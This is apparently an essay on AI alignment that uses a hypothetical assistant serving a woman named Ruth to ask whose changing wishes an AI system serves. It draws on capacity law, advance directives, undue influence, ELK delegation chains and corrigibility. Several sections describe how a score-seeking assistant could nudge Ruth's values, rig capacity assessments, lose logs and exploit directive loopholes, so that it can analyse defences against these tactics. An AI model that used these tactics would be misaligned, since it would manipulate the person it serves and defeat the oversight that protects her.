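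The models did worst on 27 people for whom the boards recommended a milder arrangement, which under Turkish law the person must request. They got about 30 per cent of these cases right and mostly recommended full guardianship instead. The summaries left out whether the person had made a request, which explains part of the failure. Aydogan and colleagues also suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. Ruth in case B has a diagnosis, so an assistant that made this mistake would take too much control away from her. The summaries came from specialists who had already examined the people, so the study did not test whether a model can assess someone by talking to her.

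### A patient whose capacity depended on a setting

A Dutch case shows how completely someone else can control whether a person has capacity. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had been receiving deep brain stimulation for three years. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help, and his doctors judged him incompetent in this state.

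Adjusting the stimulator restored his insight and judgement, but his movement became so poor that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between gave him both. He could live in a nursing home, clear-minded but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself.

The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent. He chose to have it on. As he wished, he was then legally committed to a chronic psychiatric ward.

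Both versions of the man had an interest in the outcome, but only one passed the capacity test, so the doctors knew whose answer to follow. They did not need to decide which version was the real one. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, say that deep brain stimulation can change someone's narrative identity but does not replace the person with someone else. They think the important question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating.

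But the man did not control the stimulator. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert observe that patients can stop taking pills or ignore a therapist's advice, but depend largely on a doctor to adjust the electrodes. Whoever adjusts them decides whether a competent person is available to ask. The philosopher Walter Glannon, whom Richter (2026) quotes in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, sees a paradox in the man using his autonomy to consent to a treatment that would take it away. He could not reconsider unless someone turned the stimulation down again.

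The test would not have helped if he had passed it in both states but given different answers. Each answer would have been valid when he gave it, so the result would have depended on when somebody asked. Ruth may well be in this position in case C, since a person can be cheerful and extravagant without being manic.

### Who decides when capacity fails

A person who manages money for someone else is that person's agent. Under section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a client's loss of capacity ends the agent's authority to do whatever the client can no longer do herself, but only once the agent has notice that the loss of capacity is permanent or that a court has found the client incapable. A written document can make the authority survive the loss of capacity, or begin with it. This document is called a durable power of attorney in the United States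 and a lasting power of attorney in England.

If Ruth's assistant followed the ordinary rule in case B, it could not continue the donations based on her old instruction. It would have to stop acting and wait for somebody with authority. This is safer than letting it choose between the old Ruth and the new one, but an assistant that earns its score only while it has authority has an incentive to avoid receiving the notice that would end that authority. It could avoid raising the subject of her capacity with her doctor, much as the learner on Armstrong's grid avoided asking its parents about a career.

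With a lasting power, a person Ruth chose takes over. The Act requires an adult, or allows a trust corporation for property and money, so the assistant could not hold the power itself. Someone independent must also certify that Ruth understands the document and that nobody is pressuring her to sign it. The power to make gifts is narrow, but it covers her case quite well. Her attorney may give to a charity that she supported or might have been expected to support, if the amount is reasonable for someone of her means.

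Unless Ruth left binding instructions in advance, the substitute has to decide for her. Under one standard, substituted judgement, the substitute chooses what she would have chosen if she still had capacity. Under another, the substitute chooses what is in her best interests. In English law, best interests include both her past wishes and her present feelings, so an attorney has to consider the years of giving as well as the distress the payments now cause, but has no formula for weighing them.

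People who make decisions for a patient often guess wrong about what the patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and two colleagues combined 16 studies that asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their relatives or other representatives to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time, and they were no better when the patient had chosen the representative or the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

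Several researchers have since proposed that software could do better. MacIntyre and colleagues mention a proposal by Rid and Wendler (2014) to predict the wishes of patients who have no representative, and imagine an algorithm that reads every message a patient ever sent. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on an individual's own writing for the same purpose. Such a model might well be right more than 68 per cent of the time. But if Ruth's assistant supplied the model, the assistant could help get her declared incapable and then decide what she would have wanted. An attorney who is wrong a third of the time but has no stake in the result may be the better choice.

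### Article 12 and the case for support

Some disability-rights advocates reject the whole arrangement. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it. Legal capacity is the status of holding rights and having one's decisions recognised, which differs from the ability to make a good decision.

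In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments may not deny anyone legal capacity because of poor decision-making ability, and that they should replace substitute decision-makers with supporters. If serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, the committee said, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences rather than on their view of her interests. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults.

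Under this approach, Ruth in case B would keep the decision whatever her score. Someone would explain the payment as often as necessary, find out what upsets her about it, and help her act on her answer. Since assessors agree so poorly about people like her, this is an attractive alternative to a test that might disqualify her by accident.

Critics reply that support sometimes fails, and then somebody has to decide. If Ruth is delirious and wants to post her savings through a stranger's letterbox, her helper must still decide whether to help her do it, even if the helper is called a supporter. Some critics also fear that "best interpretation" will be substitute decision-making under another name, with fewer safeguards because nobody admits to doing it. Canada and Australia ratified the convention on the understanding that they could keep substitute decision-making as a last resort.

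The psychiatrist George Szmukler proposes a middle course based on the committee's own phrase. He takes a person's "will" to be her deep and fairly stable commitments, and her "preferences" to be what she wants at the moment. Usually the two agree. If they conflict badly, he would allow others to act on her will. This would let someone protect the Dutch patient from his debts without asking whether he could repeat a list of facts. In case A, though, Ruth's stable commitment to charity conflicts with her new view until that view has lasted long enough to become stable too.

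Vossberg and colleagues describe a model by Scholten, Gather and Vollmann that keeps the capacity test but requires support before anyone applies it. This seems the most workable answer, although the evidence that support raises capacity is thin. Vossberg and colleagues showed half of their 30 patients a brain scan, a diagram and a box of medicine during the explanation, and found no significant improvement. With only 15 people in each group, they could have missed a modest one.

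### Coaching, sabotage and intact abilities

An assistant can coach the easily pleased Ruth to pass a capacity test. Tests of understanding largely check whether a person can repeat what she has just heard, so after a week of friendly rehearsal she could explain fluently where the money goes and what stopping would do. Forbidding this coaching would be hard, because the Act requires people to help her understand. An assessor can ask about something she has not rehearsed, such as what she would do if her daughter became ill or the charity was about to close. But the assistant may have prepared her for that too, and some of the preparation may have given her real understanding.

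The assistant could more easily make a critical Ruth fail, by sending her forty pages of statements the night before an assessment or booking the assessment for the late afternoon. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* warns that language models could impede patients' decision-making even without such a plan, because people must also decide whether and how to use the system.

Because assessors disagree, the assistant can also influence the result by choosing when to stop consulting them. Suppose Ruth is a borderline case whom 70 per cent of doctors would pass, and the assistant may consult up to three doctors, whose judgements are independent. If it stops as soon as one fails her, it gets a failure with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If it stops as soon as one passes her, it gets a pass with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. The assistant can therefore come close to choosing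 the result even though every doctor reports honestly. The remedy is to have somebody else choose the doctors, fix their number in advance and count every opinion.

None of these precautions helps if the assistant changes what Ruth values and leaves her abilities alone. In case D she understands the payments, remembers them, weighs them and says clearly that she wants to keep the money, so she would pass an honest test on any day. Richter takes a similar view of brain implants. If a patient's personality has changed but he can still decide, Richter thinks removing the implant would intrude too far on his autonomy, even if he had asked before the treatment for it to be removed.

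Doctors see this gap in some illnesses. Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986), in *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence*, warn that incompetence in depression, mania and anorexia nervosa can be subtle enough to mislead both assessors and courts. In 2006 Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed young women with anorexia who did well on the MacArthur test, although some cared less about dying than about gaining weight. English judges have sometimes found such patients incapable, reasoning that the illness prevents them from weighing the information. That reasoning depends on an illness, so it would not apply to Ruth in case D, who has nothing wrong with her brain.

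A stricter test could require a choice to match the person's values. The psychiatrist Edmund Howe reports that some of his colleagues want patients' choices to be basically consistent with what they have valued in the past, while others want the choices to have a reasonable basis that outsiders can appreciate. The first requirement would rule out the nudged Ruth's choice, but it would also rule out the choice of the Ruth who read for a year, locking her into her old values. The second would let outsiders decide, and many sensible people would approve of an older woman keeping more of her savings.

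### What undue influence adds

Courts have another doctrine for people who are capable of deciding but were led to their decision by someone else. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave large sums to its superior. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Years after leaving, she sued to recover what remained of the money. Nobody doubted her capacity or proved that the superior had bullied her. The Court of Appeal still held that such gifts could not stand without proof that she had made them freely, but she lost because she had waited too long to sue.

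Normally, someone who wants to undo a transaction must prove that something was wrong with it. But if she placed trust and confidence in the other party and the transaction is hard to explain by ordinary motives, the court infers undue influence unless the other party produces evidence that she acted freely, usually by showing that she had independent advice. Capacity tests do not cover the possibility, recognised by the House of Lords in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another's influence.

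The shifted burden suits a learner because nobody has to show that the assistant meant harm or find the one message that swayed Ruth. Lost logs also count against the assistant, because its operator must prove that Ruth was free. If her daughter had to prove influence instead, the assistant would gain by losing its logs.

The doctrine needs some adaptation because courts mostly look for a benefit to the influential party, and Ruth's assistant receives none of her money. A judge might also see nothing that needs explaining when a woman stops giving away a tenth of her income. The designer would have to treat a rise in the assistant's expected score as the benefit. An instruction would then raise the presumption whenever Ruth has relied heavily on the assistant and obeying it would make the assistant's work easier or its score higher. The assistant would leave the payments as they were until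 an independent adviser had talked to Ruth alone.

We can work out how good the adviser must be by reusing the figures from the nudging example. The chance of an easily pleased Ruth is 10 per cent without nudging and 60 per cent with it, and the assistant scores 9 for serving her or 5 for serving the original Ruth. Let a be the chance that the adviser accepts the easily pleased Ruth if she drifted that way by herself, and q the chance if she was nudged. If the adviser rejects her, the assistant serves the original Ruth.

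Leave her alone: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (5 + 4a) = 5 + 0.4a

Nudge her: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (5 + 4q) = 5 + 2.4q

Nudging is worthwhile for the assistant whenever q is more than a/6. To prevent this, an adviser who accepts 90 per cent of the Ruths who changed by themselves must accept fewer than 15 per cent of the nudged ones. The adviser is unlikely to manage this through conversation alone, because both kinds of Ruth may sincerely say the same things. Independent advice works best against ignorance and pressure, and the nudged Ruth is neither ignorant nor under pressure when she meets the adviser. The adviser would also have to read the assistant's messages, or ask Ruth to spend some weeks without the assistant. Time away might undo a recent shift like the short-lived one in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, but there is less reason to expect it to undo several years of influence.

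### Whether Ruth may stop the payments

In case A, Ruth has capacity and can stop the donations. She does not have to show that her new view is wise or that it resembles her old one. If she also depends on the assistant and her decision makes its work easier, an independent adviser may want to talk to her first. That takes an afternoon, and the friends she argued with can confirm how she changed her mind.

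In case B, forgetting the original instruction does not disqualify her from deciding. If somebody explains the payment calmly, and she can hold the facts in mind long enough to weigh them, she may stop it. If she cannot, her attorney or someone the court appoints decides, and could reasonably continue a modest donation or end one that frightens her every month. Under the committee's reading of Article 12, her helpers would keep trying to find out what she wants. All of these answers are defensible, as long as the assistant does not arrange the assessment or choose who decides for her.

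In case C, the result depends on how far the stimulation has affected her judgement. If she is as manic as the Dutch patient was, her present wish to spend does not count, and her doctors can ask her at a lower setting. If she is only happier and freer with money, she has capacity and the donations stop. An assistant that knows her appointments could still choose to raise the subject just before or after an adjustment.

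In case D, Ruth passes the capacity test, the donations stop, and the assistant keeps the full 2 points it gained by nudging her. Adding the shifted burden of proof would suspend her instruction until an adviser had looked into it. The assistant's gain would then depend on whether the adviser could tell if Ruth had changed her own mind or the assistant had changed it.

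## Letting the earlier person decide in advance

Under the capacity test, a doctor decides whether Ruth's present instruction counts. Under the continuity rule, a designer decides by choosing a threshold. Ruth could decide for herself instead. On the day she appoints the assistant, she could write down which later versions of her may take over:

C(p₀, pₜ, h) = yes, if p₀ approved of a successor like pₜ with a history like h

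Letting Ruth decide in advance answers the complaint that outsiders are imposing their own idea of who she really is. It also gives the assistant a target that existed before the assistant could influence her. But Ruth has to judge a person she has not yet become, and she may judge badly.

### Directives and Ulysses contracts

People already decide in advance about their medical care through advance directives, which are instructions meant to bind others after the person giving them has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, by Agnieszka Jaworska, distinguishes directives that name a substitute decision-maker from living wills, which guide the substitute's decisions. Someone can use a living will to refuse treatment if she is in a permanent vegetative state, or to insist on treatment whatever happens.

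In England, a directive refusing treatment takes effect only once its author has lost capacity. She can withdraw it at any time before then, and it also lapses if she does something clearly inconsistent with it. In 2003, before the current statute, an English judge ruled that a young woman's refusal of blood transfusions no longer applied when she was unconscious and needed blood. She had signed the refusal as a Jehovah's Witness, but had since become engaged to a Muslim man and promised to return to Islam, the faith of her birth.

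A directive on these terms could not lock Ruth into her donations in case A, but it could not protect her in case D either, because she has capacity in both cases and can cancel it.

She would need a Ulysses contract to bind a later self who can still object. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begged for release. Some people with bipolar disorder make a similar agreement with their doctors, who may then admit them to hospital at the first signs of mania even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has recognised such agreements since 2008. In a British survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021), 82 per cent of 565 people with bipolar disorder supported the idea, mostly because they expected illness to distort their thinking. Parfit's young nobleman was trying to make a Ulysses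 contract with his wife.

Ulysses's crew could safely release him once the ship had passed the island. Someone with bipolar disorder must rely on signs that are less exact, but she has usually seen them before, and her doctors have no reason to produce them. Ruth would find it harder to choose a trigger. If she tells the assistant to ignore any request to stop giving, she can't change her mind later. If she tells it to ignore her once she starts spending wildly, it may be able to cause or prevent the spending. A hospital admission would be a better trigger, because she can describe it in advance and the assistant would struggle to arrange one.

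### Margo's directive

The best-known dispute about advance directives concerns Margo, a woman with dementia. Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, retells how a medical student, Andrew Firlik, got to know her and described her as one of the happiest people he had known, although she was severely incapacitated. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up her case in *Life's Dominion* (1993) and imagined that Margo, while still competent, had asked to receive only palliative care if she ever developed dementia. If she then caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to decide whether to treat it.

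Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one values become a reality. An experiential interest ends when the person stops enjoying the thing, so giving an adult the doll she wanted as a child doesn't help her. A critical interest can outlast the person's awareness of it. If a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies.

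Dworkin argues that the interests people define for themselves while they are autonomous remain their most important ones. Margo's wish to avoid a life with dementia is therefore still hers, although she can no longer understand it. Authority returns to the earlier self only once the person has lost the general ability to run her life by her own convictions, so failing a capacity test is not always enough.

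Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, would treat Margo. A substitute has to decide how the patient's life should go from now on, and no decision can change the past. It may be sad that Margo's earlier wish goes unfulfilled, but Dresser sees no use in serving an interest the patient no longer has. She also objects that when Margo signed, she did not know what her life with dementia would be like. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people constantly make decisions without knowing how they will turn out, so ignoring Margo's for that reason would be paternalistic. This is a fair reply, but someone who makes an ordinary decision in ignorance can usually reconsider when she learns more, and Margo cannot.

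Jaworska takes a position between theirs. She points out that Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to hold genuine values with the ability to work out how to act on them. Alzheimer's disease often destroys the second long before the first. A woman who once valued her independence above everything may lose that commitment and still care deeply about her family, though she is too confused to arrange a visit. Jaworska thinks others should treat her according to the values she still has, and that a substitute decision-maker should help her act on them. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin goes further, arguing that a person's ability to control her own experience by making choices deserves protection even if the choices express no deeper values.

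An assistant could act on these positions in case B. For Dworkin, the donations resemble the sailor's boat, since strangers benefit from them whether or not Ruth remembers giving. His argument is easier to accept here than in Margo's case, because nobody has to let a contented woman die. Jaworska would want to know why the payments upset Ruth. If Ruth thinks the money should go to her daughter, she is expressing a value, and the payments should stop. If an envelope from the bank frightens her, somebody can hide it instead. An assistant might be able to tell which is true by asking her on several days, though it could also suggest the answer to her.

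### Whether a directive binds someone else

If psychological continuity is necessary for survival, severe dementia may end one individual's existence and begin another's. Margo's directive would then be one individual's attempt to control another's medical care.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock reply in *Deciding for Others* (1990) that nobody else may take over the successor's affairs if she is still a person. If she is not, the earlier individual keeps "something like a property right" over her, much as people can decide what happens to their own corpses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that extending such a right to a conscious being is controversial, because a conscious being, unlike a corpse, can enjoy things and suffer.

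Jeff McMahan reaches a related view without claiming that anyone has ceased to exist. He argues that the special concern we have for our own past and future should weaken as our psychological links to them weaken. He would still let Margo's earlier wishes prevail, partly because they belong to the longer and more unified part of her life. Jaworska answers that a period of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the present patient's survival is at stake.

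Buchanan and Brock's reply might apply to Ruth at the very end of case B. In the other three cases she is plainly a person, so if she counted as someone new, her old directive would have no authority over her. This would favor the assistant in case D, because the more thoroughly it changed her, the stronger the argument for ignoring her directive would be.

### Choosing only the next delegate

A single directive has to allow for decades of change. Ruth could make this easier by approving only tomorrow's Ruth, who would then approve the Ruth of the day after. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) outline a method of this kind for a powerful AI in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Their main subject is how to make an AI report what it knows, such as whether a thief has tampered with the camera meant to show a diamond. In an appendix, they assume this problem is solved for plain factual questions and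 ask how the answers could define a goal.

The AI forecasts many possible tomorrows. Today's person picks H₁, the person in any of those tomorrows whom she would most trust to make decisions for her. The AI predicts H₂, the person H₁ would pick in turn, and continues this way for a long time. It then chooses the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

Each choice is meant to be easy. Suppose a person's possible delegates include herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door and herself tomorrow if it leaves the door open. She might notice that one of the two missed a meal and choose the other, without working out the consequences for the next century. Usually she will delegate to a near-future version of herself, but she may choose someone wiser or someone who will outlive her. Over many steps, the delegates can learn enough to judge questions she could not have understood at the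 start.

Christiano and colleagues think the AI mostly needs to keep people safe and gather resources for them, then wait while those people work out what they want. It would not have to predict the distant delegates' opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues offer this as a sketch and leave some problems open. For example, because the future is uncertain, each person picks a probability distribution over delegates, and someone has to decide how to combine those delegates' judgements.

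Waiting is also not entirely neutral for Ruth, because she can still give the money in her account to any charity next year but cannot get back what she has already given. An assistant that tries to keep her options open would therefore tend to stop her donations before she has changed her mind.

### Separating the judge from the people in the future

If the AI scored each future by asking the people in it how happy they were, it would gain by making them easy to satisfy. Christiano and colleagues instead propose that someone from one possible future judge another, using the AI's honest answers about what would happen there. They describe this as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt proposed in 2018.

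Suppose the assistant is comparing a future in which it leaves Ruth alone with one in which it nudges her until she only wants to see her balance rise. The scores are invented:

| Who does the scoring | Future in which it leaves her alone | Future in which it nudges her |
|---|---|---|
| Each Ruth scores her own future | 5 | 9 |
| The Ruth it left alone scores both | 5 | 1 |
| The nudged Ruth scores both | 2 | 9 |

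Nudging Ruth gains the assistant 4 points if each version of Ruth scores her own future, but loses it 4 if the Ruth it left alone scores both. In the second case, making the nudged Ruth more delighted cannot raise her future's score of 1, because her own rating isn't counted.

The last row shows that separation alone is not enough. If the judge is herself a product of the nudges, the assistant still does best by nudging, so the method depends on how the chain selects its judge. She may also have to judge a future she does not understand. If she gives up and assumes that people who look so contented must be doing well, the nudged Ruth is in effect doing the scoring. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may also have different preferences from everyone in the future she is judging.

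### How small errors add up

Suppose each daily handover has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong, and no later delegate corrects the error. The chance that the chain is still sound is then about 69 per cent after a year (0.999³⁶⁵) and about 2.6 per cent after ten years.

Christiano and colleagues accept the risk and reply that people already face it, since their choices each day affect who they will be tomorrow. They have to hope that this "bucket brigade" eventually carries them to good conclusions. With an AI's help, they can be just as cautious about how they grow and what they learn as they were before.

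This is a good reply if the errors are accidental. Ruth, for example, might not notice a one-point change on a 100-point scale of generosity. If she moves one point up or down at random each day, many of the changes cancel out, and after 100 days she will typically be about 10 points from where she began. If an assistant chooses the direction each day, it can move her all 100 points, and each day's Ruth would approve the next one in good faith. The chain of psychological continuity failed in the same way.

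If the first Ruth could reject the hundredth, she could prevent this, but she could also veto everything the later Ruths had learned.

Christiano and colleagues recognise that the person choosing may miss manipulation. She can check whether a possible version of herself 24 hours from now has eaten or been shot, but she may not be able to tell that a clever conversation has started to change that version's values. They propose comparing many possible selves to see whether one is unusual, and illustrate this with an advertisement that slowly makes its viewer love paperclips. Their proposal relies on how the change came about as well as on whom she would approve.

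### Obeying the principal of the moment

Some researchers would avoid long chains by building an AI that does not try to work out what its principal will eventually want. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose an AI whose only overriding aim is to help a designated person guide, correct and control it. "Corrigible" means open to correction. Such an AI would accept being switched off, explain its reasoning, and ask for advice before taking an irreversible step. If told to maximise a company's profits, it would first ask about the time frame and the limits on its methods.

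This approach is attractive partly because it lets the person give instructions about her own future. If Ruth says today that she wants to learn about philosophy without anyone steering her, the AI teaches her without steering. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is wary of letting an AI guess such wishes. He imagines someone who wishes on Monday to feel like exercising on Tuesday but does not trust an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that pursued this person's desires might rearrange it anyway, whereas a corrigible AI would follow his instructions and leave it alone.

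A purely corrigible assistant would not have the motive in case D, because it would have no satisfaction score to raise. But this would not settle who it serves next, since on Tuesday it would take instructions from Tuesday's Ruth, whatever an advertiser, a nephew or anything else had done to her overnight. Potham and Harms plan to test whether their systems give new instructions priority over conflicting old ones, a test that Ulysses's crew would have passed only by untying him as soon as he asked.

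Potham and Harms also want a formal measure of corrigibility for use in training. Harms had published one in 2024:

corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment is how much more power the AI's behaviour gives the principal than doing nothing would. Similarity is 1 if her values are as likely to develop in each direction as they would be if the AI did nothing, and it falls towards 0 as the AI's influence on them grows. An assistant that raised Ruth's power by 10 units but reduced similarity to 0.7 would score 10 × 0.7 = 7, so it would do better to raise her power by 8 without affecting her values, which would score 8.

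Harms saw that this would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone who wanted to learn it. It would also discourage the AI from protecting her against other manipulators, because doing so changes how her values develop. He withdrew the measure a year later, after finding a more serious fault in its definition of power. An AI could raise its score by ruining the world whenever the principal's actions matched her real values, which they normally do. Harms still favours corrigibility as a goal, but nobody has a working formula for the part that Ruth needs.

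An AI could instead protect the principal's power in the long run, even against her own present choice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) gives the example of a pill that would put her into a permanent coma, where she could achieve only one goal, staying alive, instead of the several she can achieve while awake. An AI that gives enough weight to her future power will hand over the pill only if it thinks she is sufficiently rational and very unlikely to take it. Such an AI would protect the later Ruth's options, but it would also count a considered decision to give some of them up as a loss, including her original promise to give away a tenth of her income.

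### Approving what one does not understand

Margo's ignorance of life with dementia is one example of a wider problem. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks her readers to imagine that they could become vampires. Their friends have already done it, love their new lives, and insist that no human can understand what it is like. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned any other way and also changes what she cares about, as having a first child can.

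Paul argues that a person cannot make such a choice in the usual way, by imagining each future and comparing how much she would value it. She cannot imagine one of the futures well enough beforehand, and the change will alter what she values. She can still decide whether she wants to discover who she would become.

Pettigrew thinks the usual method still works. A person can estimate how likely she is to come to hold various values, partly from what has happened to others, and weigh her options accordingly. If nine in ten parents like her are glad they had children, that is evidence that she would be too. Paul worries that someone who decides from such figures has set aside her own point of view on a very personal matter.

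Evidence from people who have changed is especially weak on whether to trust them. The vampires' enthusiasm may be an effect of becoming vampires. A nudged Ruth would also be pleased with how she had turned out, and if a thousand nudged clients were surveyed, nearly all would say they were satisfied. Such a survey might help someone predict whether she will be happy after a change, but she cannot use it to determine whether the changed person should control her money.

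Ruth can more reasonably approve things she already understands, such as a way of changing her mind, a waiting period, or a person who will check on her. She might write, "Accept my new view if I reached it by reading or by arguing with people other than you, and I still hold it three months later. Otherwise, ask my sister." She can write this without foreseeing the new view. A program can easily check the three-month condition, but it would need a complete record of the assistant's messages, and probably of much else, to check how she reached the view.

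The assistant could look for gaps in the wording. It might introduce Ruth to a discussion group whose members already hold the views it is steering her toward, and then wait three months. Every conversation that changed her mind would have been with other people. It could also influence her when she renews or amends the directive. If she has to confirm it every year, she should do so with someone who has no stake in the result, and compare the new version with all the earlier ones, not only last year's.

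### What Ruth could have approved

In case A, the result depends on how much freedom Ruth gave her later self. If she wrote that the donations must continue whatever she later says, she cannot stop them. If she approved reading and argument as ways of changing her mind, the donations stop, after a short delay if she asked for one. They also stop under a chain of daily approvals, because a Ruth halfway through a book has little reason to distrust the Ruth who finishes it.

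People write directives for situations like Case B. If Ruth had said that her giving should continue through dementia, Dworkin would continue it, and Dresser would stop it if it made her miserable now. Both verdicts are defensible. In a chain of delegates, the healthy Ruth would probably not delegate to a Ruth who cannot remember the previous day. She could choose her daughter instead, much as people choose an attorney. If she left no instruction, a substitute must decide in the ways the law already provides.

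In case C, Ruth and her doctors could agree on terms before they switch on the electrodes. She cannot know what the lifted mood will feel like, so she would be unwise to promise that she will never want to spend more. She could sensibly set herself a monthly spending limit for the first six months and specify the stimulator setting at which somebody should ask her about anything larger. Ruth would decide while nobody doubted her judgement, unlike the Dutch patient, whose doctors had to ask him when he was already ill. The assistant's choice of when to ask her would then matter much less.

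In case D, Ruth could write a directive before the assistant has any influence over her. This leads to the right verdict if the directive excludes changes the assistant steered and Ruth cannot revoke it alone. Somebody else must also keep the document and be able to find out what the assistant did. The donations then continue, and the assistant gains nothing from the nudges. If each day's Ruth instead approves the next day's, every nudge is too small for her to object to, and the assistant keeps the full 2 points unless a judge it has not influenced does the scoring.

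## Asking how the change came about

A directive that excludes changes that the assistant steered would protect Ruth in case D, but somebody still has to decide what counts as steering. Judges face a narrow version of this problem when they decide whether a gift resulted from undue influence. Philosophers have asked a more general question: if two people want exactly the same thing, can the way each came to want it settle whether the wish is really theirs?

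### Chuck and Sally

The philosopher Alfred Mele built a much-discussed pair of cases around this question. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was young, cruelty sometimes made him squeamish, but he trained himself not to feel that way because he wanted to be someone who does as he pleases. Sally is one of the kindest people alive and worked hard to become so. One night, manipulators erase her values without her consent and give her Chuck's. The next day she kills someone and has no doubts about it.

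Many people blame Chuck but hesitate to blame Sally, although the two now have the same values. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends this reaction by arguing that someone is not responsible for an action if three conditions hold. First, his values, for which he was himself responsible, had for years ruled out even wanting to do it. Second, recent manipulation to which he did not consent suddenly and radically reversed those values. Third, the reversal left him unable to refrain, or able to refrain only because of other values the manipulators gave him.

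*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses one explanation, which is that Sally's new attitudes bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, while Chuck's did not. These capacities include the ability to assess one's values critically and decide whether to keep them.

Mele requires only that people lack a certain kind of bad history, not that they have a good one. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to give up any of them. If such a being is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does.

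This choice determines what a program does when records are missing. If the rule requires a good history, Ruth loses her authority whenever the logs are lost. If it requires only the absence of a bad history, the assistant benefits from losing the logs. A designer could avoid both results by requiring a complete record of the assistant's behaviour but no record of Ruth's.

A bad history also matters only if it bears on the decision at hand. Mele describes Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Mele expects few readers to deny that Phil is responsible for his good deed. Similarly, if the assistant has changed Ruth's taste in music, that is no reason to ignore what she says about her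 savings.

### Frankfurt's reply and Christman's test

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks history is irrelevant. If someone wholeheartedly endorses the desire he acts on, and it fits with the rest of his mind, then, in words Mele quotes, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt adds that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, so a manipulator who gives someone a new character only does deliberately what upbringing does anyway. Taylor Cyr calls this a structuralist account because it depends only on how a person's mind is arranged when he acts. The popular objection is that brainwashing could produce the same arrangement.

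Frankfurt's argument is strong against anyone who thinks a wish is ours only if nothing influenced it, since nobody has such wishes. But the assistant, unlike an upbringing, can respond to the rule. If the rule gives authority to any version of Ruth who is wholehearted, the assistant gains by making her wholehearted about whatever is easiest to provide. A designer can therefore reject Frankfurt's view as a rule for a learner and still accept it as an account of blame.

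The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* says that autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed testing a desire by asking how it developed. The desire passes if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. She must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and unimpaired in her ability to reflect.

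To apply the test in case D, somebody could show Ruth all the assistant's messages and explain what it gained from them. The result depends on which Ruth reads them. The nudged Ruth likes how she turned out and may not mind, while the original Ruth would have been furious. Yet before case A, the original Ruth might also have refused to open a book she knew would end her giving, so asking her can cause lock-in. Christman's wording suggests asking while the change is under way. An independent person could tell Ruth every month which way the messages have been pushing her, which would at least give her a chance to object before she stops caring.

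### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann applies these questions to AI in a sequence of essays, *The Value Change Problem*. She argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. "Legitimate" describes how a change came about, just as we can call an election legitimate without liking the winner. She provisionally judges legitimacy by how much the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

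She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley was never interested in jazz, but a recommendation feed keeps showing jazz videos until Finley is obsessed. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's is somewhere in between, because nobody used force, but Finley didn't set out to change and the company behind the feed may profit from compulsive viewing.

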